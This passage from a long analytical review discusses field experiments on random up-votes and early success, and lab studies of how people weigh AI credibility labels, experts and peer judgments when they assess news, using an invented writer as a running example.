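| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comments on the unnamed news site | 101,281 | Final score up 25% | No lasting change |
| Posts on Reddit | 93,019 | Final score up 11% | Final score down 5% |
| Comments on Reddit | 96,486 | No clear change in the average | Final score down 37% |

The gain came from a small minority of posts. Half of all posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and a false up-vote didn't change that median. But it made a post 7.9% more likely to reach a score of 1,000 and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. A false down-vote lowered the median from 2 to 1 but didn't make a post less likely to reach a high score.

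A few huge scores dominate these averages, so they need some care. For posts, the conclusion holds up under tests that compare whole distributions of scores. The comment results are less reliable. Each comment was supposed to have an equal chance of each treatment, but 35,704 got an up-vote, 31,830 a down-vote and 28,952 nothing. Chance alone would produce gaps of a few hundred between groups of this size, but the largest gap is nearly 7,000. The paper's introduction also gives a larger total of 128,316 comments. Perhaps some comments dropped out unevenly, in which case the groups may not have been alike. An effect of up-votes on comments also appears in the distribution tests but not in the averages.

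With that caution, the Reddit results contradict the 2013 finding that users correct false down-votes. Glenski and colleagues at first called the reason unclear. Visibility is a plausible explanation. The unnamed site in the 2013 study listed comments by how recent they were, so a false down-vote didn't hide a comment from readers, and those who thought it unfair could correct it. Reddit sorts comments by votes and shows only the top 200 by default. In a long thread, a single down-vote may push a new comment out of view, where users won't correct its score. Errors also went uncorrected in van de Rijt's experiment when participants could not reach the better option.

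Visibility probably also explains much of the gain for posts. Glenski and Weninger argue that the false up-vote moved a post to where more people saw it, and since most votes on Reddit are up-votes, more viewers meant a higher score. If so, a post can rise without its score swaying any voters. The timing results fit this explanation only loosely. A vote on a post had about the same effect after an hour as it did immediately, but an up-vote on a comment had no detectable effect if it came an hour late.

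*Good Question!* (2026) studies the effects of randomly up-voting questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. It examines the mixture of approval and visibility directly, because an up-vote there both encourages the person who asked and changes where the question appears. A credibility score that appears as a label and also feeds a ranking would mix the same two effects. If an operator removed the label to end herding, the ranking effect would remain.

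### Random gifts to people

In 2014, Arnout van de Rijt and three co-authors gave early successes to randomly chosen people on four websites to test whether more success would follow. Healy (2014), in *success breeds success up to a point*, quotes their results at length.

| Website | Whom they chose from | The gift | Later success without the gift | Later success with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
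| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 new projects with no funding | A share of the funding goal | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new, unrated reviews | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Wikipedia | 521 editors from the most productive 1% | An award | Fewer awards from other editors | More awards from other editors |
| Change.org (petitions) | 200 recent petitions | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

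The figures exclude the gifts themselves. On Kickstarter, 70% of the projects with a gift attracted at least one other donor, compared with 39% of those without one. The petition result was small enough that it could be due to chance.

These experiments come closest to giving a person an early credibility score, especially the one on Wikipedia, where the award goes to the editor and not to a single edit. The researchers thought all 305 reviews were very helpful, and all 521 editors were unusually productive, so the experiments didn't test false verdicts. The results describe what happens when some of the deserving get early recognition and others don't. Two equally reliable writers who start with scores of 100 and 60 are in the same position, except that the writer with the 60 has been criticized, not just left without praise.

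### Whether bigger gifts bring bigger gains

In a further Kickstarter test, the researchers gave projects either nothing, 1% of the funding goal from one donor, or 1% from each of four donors. Later funding went to 32% of the projects with no gift, 74% of those with one donor and 87% of those with four.

The first donor added 42 percentage points and the next three together added 13, a difference too small to rule out chance. Some of the flattening occurs because a percentage can't go above 100. Odds have no upper limit, and when measured that way the returns still diminish, but less sharply. The first donor multiplied the odds of further funding by about six, and the next three together multiplied them by a little over two.

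The researchers conclude that arbitrary advantages create lasting gaps, but that cumulative advantage alone may be unable to produce extreme inequality. They also expect people to exploit the effect, for example by selling early endorsements. Diminishing returns would limit that trade, because an endorsement helps most when someone has none. The same pattern implies that a scorer's first published score matters far more than later ones of the same kind.

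van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, returned to petitions with a cleaner design. They wrote 400 petitions against economic inequality, one for each combination of 50 US states, four tax policies and two styles of argument. Each petition started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from students and staff who really did support it. None of these numbers was high enough to put a petition on the site's list of popular ones, so the count could influence only people who had already found the petition.

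After the researchers excluded people who had signed several of the petitions (one signed 321), petitions that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 further signatures, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. That is a relative increase of 72%, but about 150 initial signatures produced only one extra signature. With repeat signers included, the trend could easily be due to chance.

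The design of the 2016 petition study may partly explain why its results differ from Kickstarter's. Every petition had at least five signatures, so the study didn't test the effect of going from none to some, where the Kickstarter gain was largest. The researchers also removed any boost from visibility, which they suspect could make the total feedback much stronger in ordinary campaigns.

Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, interpret the effect of the 2014 gifts as a multiplier that stays mostly stable over time. If a lucky early score doubled a writer's rate of new readers from 25 a month to 50, she would be 25 readers ahead after one month and 300 ahead after a year, but she would still be gaining readers twice as fast. The gap would widen steadily, without the runaway growth that people fear or the self-correction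 that van de Rijt found in other settings.

### Awards from a bot, and hostile comments

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested whether an early reward has a different effect when it comes from a machine. From April 2025 to January 2026, they gave $1 awards to fairly new Reddit users from accounts that looked either human or plainly automated. The accompanying message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. Including a control group that got nothing, there were nine groups of about 270 users each.

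Awards didn't make users write more in the next 12 hours, and later posts and comments by award winners didn't attract more votes or replies. Recipients were more likely to send a private thank-you to the human account than to the bot. The only apparent effect on activity was that people who won a bot's lottery wrote less than the control group (p = 0.009 for the amount of text), which may be due to chance. The researchers had planned to correct for multiple comparisons but reported uncorrected figures, and correcting for only the eight comparisons of an award with no award would raise that p-value to about 0.07.

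Awards led to more awards on Wikipedia but not on Reddit, because the Wikipedia recipients were among the site's most productive editors and their awards were judgments from fellow contributors. Reddit users could see that a newcomer had received an award but not who gave it or why, so they learned only that someone had spent a dollar. The Reddit experiment therefore tested how recipients respond to praise from a bot, not how an audience treats someone a machine has praised. No published field experiment appears to have randomly assigned people credibility scores labelled as AI-generated and tracked how much attention they got.

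Research on hostile comments suggests that public criticism could attract attention as well as reduce it. For *Social Media Comments*, Donati and Song (2026) worked with a racial justice organisation to randomise which comments a million US Facebook users saw under its posts. Opposing comments led to more clicks, comments and reactions, according to Columbia Business School. A low score beside Pryce's article might similarly make people curious or angry enough to open it. But if readers came to mock her, or if their angry replies caused a feed to show the article more widely, she could end up with a larger audience that trusted her less.

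### What random assignment can and can't establish

Without random assignment, feedback can be impossible to detect, even with unlimited data. Gelastopoulos and colleagues show this with the Pólya urn. In one case, every writer starts out equal, and each new reader either recommends a writer or passes, with the odds set by what earlier readers did. In the other, each writer has a fixed appeal, anywhere from 0 to 100% with equal probability, and readers ignore one another. A writer's chance of winning over the first two readers is one in three in both cases. Every possible sequence of reader decisions is also equally likely in both, so no statistical test on the writers' records could distinguish feedback that amplifies early luck from fixed differences in appeal.

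Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that for any model based on fixed differences, there is a model based on feedback that fits the data equally well. So if an AI scorer's top-rated writers stayed on top for ten years, researchers couldn't tell whether those writers were more reliable or had simply benefited from high early scores. They can find out by raising some writers' scores at random, because these increases are unrelated to the writers' reliability.

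These experiments don't show how long the effect of a random boost would last over a career. The Reddit researchers measured outcomes after four days, the Epinions results cover two weeks, and the Wikipedia results cover a month. The effect of false up-votes on the unnamed news site was still visible after five months, but attention to an online item often ends early. The petitions in the 2014 study had almost stopped gaining signatures after two weeks. A gap that remains when people stop voting might have closed if they had continued. People who write for a living keep producing new work, so a wrong score has more time to fade but can also harm more articles.

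Votes from strangers also don't show how people would treat a verdict from an apparent authority. Research grants offer better evidence, though they are not awarded at random. Applicants who score just above the funding cut-off are nearly the same as those just below it, so comparing the two groups comes close to random assignment. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a competition in which applicants just above the cut-off went on to win more than twice as much later funding as those just below. Winners received money, which a credibility score doesn't provide, and could put more resources into further applications. But part of the gap arose because the losers stopped competing. A writer who saw her own low score and stopped pitching to editors would widen the gap between high- and low-scoring writers in the same way, even if no editor had seen the score.

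## Experiments in which people see an AI's credibility verdict

People may respond differently to an AI's verdict that a story is false than to a false up-vote. The up-vote suggests only that one stranger liked a comment, while the verdict looks more like a ruling. Researchers have tested this in online experiments where participants judge news stories with or without an AI label. In the experiments most relevant to feedback loops, participants also see what earlier readers decided.

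### Eleven readers and one label

Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, built chains of readers much like those in the cascade models. They recruited 538 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each of them ten short news stories about Covid-19 from a set of 20 true and 20 false ones. Participants read each story, judged it real or fake, and then saw the answers of everyone before them in the same chain. They could then change their own answer, and the next person also saw their final answer. Most chains had 11 people.

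In 160 of the chains, nobody saw an AI label. In another 160, people saw an AI's "real" or "fake" label together with the story. In the last 160, they saw the label and the earlier readers' answers only after recording their first judgment. The AI was a simple text classifier that classified 75% of the stories correctly. The researchers tuned it to that level so that there would be enough mistakes to study, and they didn't tell participants how accurate it was.

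Participants' judgments moved towards the AI's label whether it was right or wrong. On stories the AI got right, labels raised accuracy by 0.17 standard deviations (Cohen's d) if people saw them first and by 0.15 if they saw them afterwards. (Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. For yes-or-no answers like these, 0.17 is about eight percentage points.) On stories the AI got wrong, labels lowered accuracy. Across all the stories, they had no clear effect on individual accuracy.

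The timing of the label made no clear difference to final accuracy. People who saw the label first tended to start out agreeing with it, while those who saw it later changed their minds if it contradicted them. A label that matched someone's first judgment had little effect, even when it was correct. Lu and colleagues suspect that people took a contradiction as a sign that the AI had information they lacked.

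The label's effect on the majority view neither grew nor shrank as the chains got longer. This is mild evidence against runaway herding, though chains of 11 people are short. The experiment also tested only half of a feedback loop, because readers' answers never affected the label.

The labels had even less effect on sharing than on belief. Participants said how likely they were to share each story, from 0 to 100%, and no label reliably changed their answers. People were four to six points less willing to share true stories that were wrongly labeled, but this difference could be due to chance. If stated willingness to share is a fair guide to attention, the labels affected attention less than belief.

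A follow-up with 1,098 new participants added pictures to the stories and had some participants work alone. The main results held. The researchers also report that labels shown first had larger effects on people who could see others' answers. Most of these differences are tiny, such as 0.27 versus 0.24 for accuracy when the AI was right. They count as highly significant only because the test compared 1,000 random resamples of the same data, which is enough to make almost any gap significant.

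Wrong labels reduced people's ability to tell real stories from fake ones by 0.25 standard deviations when they worked alone and by 0.69 when they could see others' answers. The gap seems to come mainly from differences between the two groups that saw no label, so it is weak evidence that a crowd amplifies an AI's mistakes.

### How much weight people gave the label

Lu and colleagues tested their 2026 cascade model on the data from the 538 participants. Under the model, everyone should have copied the AI. Participants' own first impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time, so a label that was 75% accurate was worth about 18 first impressions. But the first person in a chain agreed with the label about 65% of the time. All eleven people agreed with it in only 4% of the chains where the label came first and 12% of those where it came later.

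To find out how people actually combined the evidence, the researchers fitted a weighted sum to each person's final answer:

total = constant + (weight of AI) × c + (weight of self) × s + (weight of peers) × T

c is +1 if the AI labelled the story real and −1 if it labelled it fake, s is the person's first judgment on the same scale, and T is the number of earlier readers who called the story real minus the number who called it fake. The higher the weighted sum, the more likely the person was to answer "real". Only the ratios between the weights can be interpreted, because all the weights are smaller for someone who answers more erratically.

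On average, people gave the AI's verdict about half the weight of their own first impression (0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67). They gave it as much weight as the answers of 3.5 earlier readers when they saw it after making their first judgment, and 6.1 when they saw it before.

Suppose a reader's first impression is that an article by Joan Pryce, the invented energy writer, is true. In the group that saw the label later, each earlier reader's answer counted about 0.15 times as much as a private impression. Without a label, "false" answers would therefore have to outnumber "true" answers by about seven to turn the reader against the article. If an AI also labels the article false, a margin of four is enough. The label has probably already persuaded some of the earlier readers.

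The shift from 3.5 to 6.1 seems at odds with the finding that timing made no clear difference to accuracy, but the fitted weights may explain the discrepancy. When the label came first, the AI's weight was only slightly higher (0.47 against 0.42), while the weight of earlier readers was about a third lower. Showing the label first may therefore have reduced people's reliance on earlier readers more than it increased their reliance on the AI. This reading is tentative because it assumes that both groups' answers were equally erratic.

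The estimate that people trust themselves twice as much as the AI also calls for caution, because it comes only from participants who had to record a first judgment before they saw the label. People may stick to an answer they have already given. Someone scrolling through a news feed doesn't record a judgment first, and may not have a view of the story before noticing the label.

People also varied widely around the average. In the group that saw the label later, about 46% gave their own impression far more weight than the AI's verdict, and 34% didn't fit clearly into any type. The remaining 20% or so gave the AI about 1.8 times the weight of their own impression, enough to meet the model's condition for copying the label. In the group without labels, nobody gave any single earlier reader that much weight.

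A chain of 11 would contain about two of these followers on average, and later readers couldn't tell their answers from independent opinions.

### Adding an expert

On real platforms, readers also see comments from people who claim to know the subject. *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that put an AI, other readers and an apparent expert side by side. The experiments used 40 health headlines, half of them true. For most of these headlines, people in a pilot study were right only 50% to 60% of the time.

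The researchers first collected chains of ordinary readers' judgments about headlines, some with AI labels and some without. They then cut each chain to its first three, five or seven judgments and added one from an "expert", marked with a graduation cap. The expert was fictional, and its judgments were correct exactly half the time. New participants judged each headline after seeing the chain and, in some groups, the AI's label. The researchers told them only at the end that the expert was invented.

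In the first experiment, participants believed that experts had claimed their own expertise, and in the second, they believed that the researchers had verified it. The AI was always right in both. The third experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model that judged 80% of the headlines correctly, and a simple classifier that judged 55% correctly.

| Experiment | Participants in the main phase | Expert | AI's accuracy | Effect on accuracy when the AI was right | Effect on accuracy when the AI was wrong |
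| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 201 | Self-described | 100% | +0.35 | None wrong |
| 2 | 208 | "Verified" | 100% | +0.38 | None wrong |
| 3 | 373, including both AI groups | Self-described | 80% | +0.23 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 373, including both AI groups | Self-described | 55% | +0.29 | −0.46 |

The effects are in standard deviations. In the first experiment, the always-correct AI also raised truth discernment by 1.04. Truth discernment is how often a person calls real news real, minus how often they call fake news real. Someone who accepts 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones scores 30 points. The effects on accuracy and discernment look very different in size because the researchers calculated accuracy from single answers, which are noisy, and discernment from each person's 16 answers together.

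The researchers' fitted equation implies that participants judged about 51% of headlines correctly without the AI and about 68% with it. They got roughly a third wrong with the AI's help, even though its labels were always correct. This fits the earlier finding that most people give an AI too little weight when they know little about the subject.

The AI affected accuracy more when it contradicted the expert (0.41) than when it agreed (0.29), probably in part because people who had already heard the right answer from the expert had less to gain. The AI was always right in this experiment, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the AI contradicts an expert who is right.

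In the third experiment, the AI was sometimes wrong. The equation fitted to the data estimates that a participant would be right about 60% of the time with a correct expert and no AI, but only about 35% of the time with a correct expert and a wrong AI label. In all three experiments, the AI's label influenced people more than the expert's view, though verification roughly doubled the expert's influence. However, the expert was represented only by a graduation cap beside a one-word verdict. A named doctor who explained why a headline was wrong might do much better against the AI.

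### Influence that travels through other readers

The AI's labels changed the judgments of earlier readers in the chain, and those judgments then swayed the participants. In Lu and colleagues' regressions, the AI's label and the earlier readers' accuracy each predicted whether a participant was right, so the AI seems to have influenced participants both directly and through the earlier readers.

The label's direct effect is well established because participants were randomly assigned to see a label or not. The size of its indirect effect, through earlier readers' judgments, is less certain. An easy headline makes both the earlier readers and the participant more likely to be right, which can look like influence in a regression. Isolating the crowd's effect would have required a group that saw a chain of AI-influenced judgments without the label, and there was no such group.

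Participants showed some awareness of the problem. They gave less weight to correct earlier readers who agreed with the AI, but did not discount those who disagreed with it. This is how people should weigh earlier readers under the cascade model. The discount was slight, though, and readers on a platform may not know whether commenters saw a credibility score before writing.

### What a wrong verdict costs

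In the table, a wrong label did more harm than a right one did good. With the 80% accurate AI, right labels were common enough to produce a small overall gain of 0.10, or about five percentage points, but with the 55% accurate AI there was no gain. If the effects in the table held at other levels of accuracy, labels would start to help on balance once the AI was right about slightly more than 60% of headlines.

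An AI that meets that threshold brings an average gain, but it can still harm people whose true statements it marks as false. When the 80% accurate AI labelled a true headline fake, people said they were less willing to share it (by 0.27 standard deviations). This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a wrong AI verdict can shrink the audience for accurate writing, although the experiment measured only people's stated willingness to share, on a seven-point scale.

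Groups didn't correct the mistakes either. In the 2022 chains, when the AI was wrong, the majority of readers was right in only 33% of chains if the label came first and 38% if it came later, compared with about 54% when there was no label. When the AI was right, the majority was right 71% of the time with either label timing. Over all the stories, this works out to about 61% or 62% accuracy with labels and 54% without, both well below the 75% that the chains would have reached by copying the AI every time.

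The evidence about wrong labels comes from few stories. An AI that labels 75% of 40 stories correctly mislabels ten, and each group had four chains for each of those ten. Lu and colleagues found that agreement with the AI ranged from 12% to 100% depending on the story, so a few unusually convincing or silly stories could have shifted the results.

People's ignorance of the subject is a bigger limitation. A crowd can correct an AI only if its members have useful impressions of their own, and these participants' impressions were little better than guesses. Engineers reading Pryce on grid capacity would be more likely to spot a wrong verdict, but readers who came to her newsletter to learn about the subject would be more like these participants.

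The kind of mistake an AI makes also matters. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, with 2,159 American participants in all, that showed ChatGPT 3.5's fact-checks to people judging 40 political headlines. The AI caught 90% of the false headlines, but it labelled 20% of the true ones false, was unsure about another 65%, and recognised only 15% as true. DeVerna and colleagues concluded that such fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

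The model is several generations old, and current ones would do better on these headlines. The pattern could still recur wherever true claims are hard to confirm, as when only one journalist has reported a story. A scorer that is good at catching falsehoods could then give its lowest credibility scores to original reporting. Mistaken warnings can also lower trust in accurate content, which researchers call "tainted truth", according to the literature review in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026).

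### Does an AI's label outrank other signals?

The title of the experiment by Hoq and colleagues, *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, overstates its results. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,000 participants to four groups. One saw plain headlines, and another saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline. A third saw labels from Ground News, a service that classifies the political leaning of news coverage, and the last saw those labels with the leaning reversed. Everyone rated the same 21 political headlines from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for how likely they were to share them.

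Ground News labels raised perceived accuracy most, with ChatGPT's close behind, while ChatGPT's labels raised willingness to share most. Hoq and colleagues also mention statistical models, which they don't show, where ChatGPT had the largest overall influence on accuracy ratings. Both accuracy findings could be true, because Ground News labels raised ratings across the board, while ChatGPT's could have raised some and lowered others, and such shifts partly cancel out in an average.

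The comparison is also uneven, because a label about political leaning doesn't indicate whether a headline is true. Ground News is only one kind of institution, and a verdict from a newspaper's fact-checkers might have had a different effect. The title's claim about engagement is better supported, since the simulated likes, shares and comments had no reliable effect on either rating.

ChatGPT's labels had a more even effect across political groups than Ground News labels did. Ground News labels worked well on headlines that suited the participant's politics but poorly on others, and they were least persuasive to conservatives. ChatGPT's labels raised accuracy ratings by similar amounts among liberals, moderates and conservatives, though liberals reacted most strongly to negative labels. With the vague label "somewhat accurate", participants were nearly twice as willing to share headlines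 that matched their own side as headlines from the other side. In the cascade model, a moderate score leaves readers room to use their own judgment, and party loyalty may have influenced that judgment here.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* cites a study by Horne, which found that among people with little trust in news organisations, warnings from AI lowered trust more than warnings from other sources. If the same holds for verdicts on journalists, a service like Objection would have its greatest effect on readers who already distrust the press.

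### Did the labels follow the headlines?

In Hoq and colleagues' experiment, the reported statistics imply that ChatGPT's labels accounted for about a third of the variation in accuracy ratings among participants who saw them. That would make ChatGPT extremely persuasive if the labels had been random.

Hoq and colleagues almost certainly didn't randomise the labels. They describe them as ChatGPT's assessments and don't report randomising them. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) analyses what appear to be the same ratings, grouped by headline, political affiliation and label. This gives 63 combinations, which equals 21 headlines times three affiliations, so each headline seems to have had one fixed label.

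People will rate a headline about a budget vote as more accurate than one saying that a senator is secretly a robot, whether or not ChatGPT has labelled them. If ChatGPT labels the first "accurate" and the second "inaccurate", ratings will therefore match the labels even if everyone ignores them. To measure persuasion, the researchers would have to show the same headline with different labels to different people, or compare each labelled headline with the same headline in the group that saw no labels.

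Hoq and Weninger make the second comparison. Seeing AI labels raised accuracy ratings slightly on average, and whether people saw them accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in ratings. This figure probably understates the influence of individual labels, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. The effect varied by headline, but the published results don't show how much an "inaccurate" label lowered a headline's rating on average. The persuasive effect of such a label therefore accounts for somewhere between 0.3% and a third of the variation.

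The experiments by Lu and colleagues avoid this problem. Their AIs also gave each story a fixed label, but the researchers compared people who saw the label with people who judged the same stories without it. Their estimates are therefore better evidence that an AI's verdict changes minds, although the stories covered only health topics.

Hoq and Weninger mainly tested whether language models could stand in for human participants. They gave three models short descriptions of the participants and asked them to rate the headlines as those people would. Seeing AI labels accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in ratings by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, close to the human figure, but about 17% in ratings by a small Llama model from Meta. The models were imitating people, not choosing sources for themselves, but an AI agent built on a small model might still follow another system's credibility scores far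 more closely than a human reader would.

### Verdicts on a person or an outlet

Every experiment described so far attached the AI's verdict to a single story or headline. As with the field experiments, nobody seems to have attached an AI credibility score to a named writer or news outlet and measured how people then treated their work. The closest may be *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a lie detection study in which participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to spot who was telling the truth with help from an AI. Some participants learned how accurate the AI was. The verdict was about people, but they were strangers in one transcript, with no earlier record and no later work for the verdict to affect.

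Without such experiments, it isn't clear how far the effect of a verdict spreads. If an AI marks one of Pryce's articles as false, readers may doubt that article and judge the next one afresh. A score of 60 beside her name might lower their trust in everything she writes. Or it might do very little, because a score for a person gives readers less information about a particular article than a verdict on that article would. Scores for people could have larger or smaller effects than those measured for headlines, and there is no good way to tell which.

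Readers may also already know the person being scored. Few participants probably had a view on an obscure health headline, but a subscriber who has read Pryce for three years has plenty of her own evidence, which a new reader lacks. A score might therefore affect new writers more than established ones, even if it were equally accurate for both.

The experiments also required participants to judge every story, including those the AI had labelled fake. On a real site, a reader who sees a low score can skip the article and never find out whether the score was fair. Questions about sharing come closest to measuring this choice, but they only cover what people would do with a story they have already read. Since participants saw labels throughout, the results don't show how well people judge stories after the labels are gone, though other experiments have tested this.

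The effect of having no score is also unclear. Lu and colleagues describe an "implied truth effect", in which people who see warnings on some false stories assume that stories without a warning have passed a check. If a scorer only flagged unreliable writers, unscored newcomers might benefit from the same assumption. If it also gave high scores, a missing score could look suspicious. An experiment in which every headline has a label can't show which of these effects would occur.

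## Experiments on whether people keep judging for themselves

Relying on credibility scores could affect readers' judgment in three ways. Their answers could become more alike. They could put less effort into judging, for example by giving up on hard cases. They could also judge worse than before once the score is gone. Any of these can happen alone, because readers who think hard about the same AI verdict may still end up agreeing, and readers who have stopped trying may still be able to judge well. Researchers have tested all three effects, though mostly with estimates, faces and headlines.

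### Estimates that converge without improving

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, recruited 144 students in Zurich and split them into groups of 12. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and gave five successive estimates for each of six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Between rounds, students saw only their own last answer on two questions, the group's average on two others, and everyone's estimates so far on the remaining two. Students earned money for good estimates in every round and nothing for agreeing with the group.

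The average first guess for the number of murders was 838, and the right answer was 198. A few wild overestimates caused most of that error, so the researchers used the geometric mean, which gives very large numbers less weight and came to 174. Across all the questions, the geometric mean of the group's guesses was closer to the right answer than an individual student's first guess 77% of the time.

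When students could see other people's estimates, the spread shrank sharply, but the group's answer became only slightly more accurate, and not reliably so. A simple identity explains how both can happen. If you square all the distances, then:

group's error = average individual error − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance of the guesses from the group's mean. Suppose three readers guess what percentage of claims by Joan Pryce, the invented energy writer, are right. The true figure is 80, and they guess 50, 70 and 90. Their mean is 70, so the group's squared error is 100 (an average individual error of 367 minus a diversity of 267). After seeing one another's guesses, they change them to 65, 70 and 75. The average individual error falls to 117, but diversity falls to 17, so the group's error is still 100. All three guesses are now below the true figure. An editor who saw only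 the second set would conclude that readers were fairly sure Pryce deserved about 70.

Lorenz and colleagues found the same thing in Zurich. They ranked each group's 12 estimates and gave the group 6 points if the truth fell between the middle two, 5 if it fell within the middle four, and so on down to 0 if it fell outside the whole range. Groups whose members saw each other's estimates scored about a point lower than groups whose members didn't. The members who saw the estimates also became more confident, although their group's accuracy had hardly changed.

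### When influence helps a group

Other researchers found this result hard to reconcile with earlier work. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites experiments in which anonymous panels did better when members received statistics or arguments from one another.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether the outcome depends on who influences whom. Participants in groups of 40 estimated things like the number of candies in a jar or the share of a crowd wearing hats. They then had two chances to revise, each time after seeing the average answer of their "neighbours" in the network. In 13 groups, everyone had four neighbours. In another 13, one person was linked to all 39 others, who saw only that person's answer. Members of eight control groups revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

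The table gives the error of the group's mean, measured in standard deviations of people's first answers.

| Group | Error before influence | Error after two revisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal network | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Star, central answer on the side of the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, central answer on the wrong side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

Answers in the equal networks converged a lot, as they had in Zurich, but error also fell in 12 of the 13 groups. People with worse first answers revised them more, even allowing for how far away their neighbours' answers were (a correlation of 0.25). Accurate people changed their answers less and so ended up with more influence. The researchers attribute the drop in error to this difference.

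The two studies' results differ less than their titles suggest. Both found a large loss of diversity and a small gain in accuracy, which was too small to be reliable in Zurich and about 11% in the equal networks. The Zurich groups weren't centralised either, since everyone saw the same information about everyone. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* attributes the conflicting results in this literature partly to how people's first guesses are spread out. The murder question shows why that could matter. A student who guessed 170 and moved slightly towards the displayed average of about 838 would get closer to the truth, while one who moved halfway would overshoot it and land at 504.

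### Why an AI verdict resembles the star

A credibility score that every reader sees occupies the same place as the person at the centre of the star, and its effect depends mostly on the direction in which it pulls readers' guesses. Suppose the correct answer about Pryce is 80, readers' average guess is 70, and they move 37% of the way towards a published score, as participants typically did in their first revision. A score of 95 would raise their average to 79, while a score of 65 would lower it to 68. Both scores are off by 15 points, but only the one that is too low, as readers' guesses already are, makes their average less accurate. An AI scorer that has learned from what people write could easily share their mistakes, such as underrating newcomers.

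The comparison with an AI isn't exact, because the people at the centre of the star networks were ordinary participants whose accuracy on one question barely predicted their accuracy on another (correlations of 0.03 to 0.04). Whether they moved the group toward or away from the right answer was therefore a matter of luck. A good AI could be more accurate than its readers on most questions, so its central position would help more often than it hurt. But its errors could also be systematic, and would then affect the same writers every time.

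The central participants could also learn from the average of the other 39 answers, and their error fell from 0.98 to 0.78. By contrast, a published score changes only when its operator updates it. The screens looked the same in both kinds of network, so people in the star network had no sign that the "average" came from one person. An AI label does show its source, which can make people follow it more.

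### Picking up an AI's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built a small feedback loop from start to finish. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "sad" 65% of the time.

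New participants then judged 300 sets. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could change theirs. In a baseline period without the AI, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. With the AI, "sad" made up 50.7% of their initial answers in the first block and 61.4% in the last. They gave these initial answers before seeing the AI's answer for that set, so they had picked up its bias rather than copied it.

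Other participants saw people's answers instead, about 55% of which were "sad". These participants did not become reliably more biased. To separate the effect of the answers from the effect of their label, Glickman and Sharot also ran the experiment with the labels swapped.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "Sad" answers, first block to last block |
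| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| People | People | 11% | No reliable rise |
| AI | People | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |

Labeling other humans' answers as "AI" roughly tripled how often people gave way to them. The slower change in people's own judgments depended on both the label and the answers, and it was largest when AI answers were labeled as AI. If readers respond to credibility scores in the same way, a mediocre scorer could gain a good deal of influence from being labeled as AI.

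The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced a 3-point tilt. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it called every set sad. If nothing in the picture helps to predict the answer, always guessing the more common answer minimises errors. Similarly, if human raters disagreed almost at random about little-known writers but called them unreliable 53% of the time, a scorer trained on those ratings could mark nearly all of those writers unreliable.

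A second experiment used simple programs instead of a trained model. Participants estimated what percentage of dots moved from left to right, and again gave their own answer first. One program was always right, one was about 25 points too high, and one was noisy. After 30 rounds with the biased program, 120 participants' own estimates had risen about two points. People who spent five blocks with it ended up overestimating by about five points, a fifth of the program's bias. The accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. So accurate scores can also improve readers' own judgment.

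People believed the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally. A reader who says a bad scorer has no effect on her may therefore be wrong.

The third experiment comes closest to judgments about people. It used Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator that depicted financial managers as white men 85% of the time. Participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and genders and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. After seeing the generated images, they chose white men 38% of the time, up from 32%. The share didn't rise in a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns. The generator didn't judge anyone, so people may absorb a pattern from an AI's output without being told to believe it.

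None of these results shows how long the bias lasts. Glickman and Sharot leave that question open, and participants completed the tasks within a single study, seeing far more AI answers per hour than a newspaper reader would.

### An AI that predicts the reader's own view

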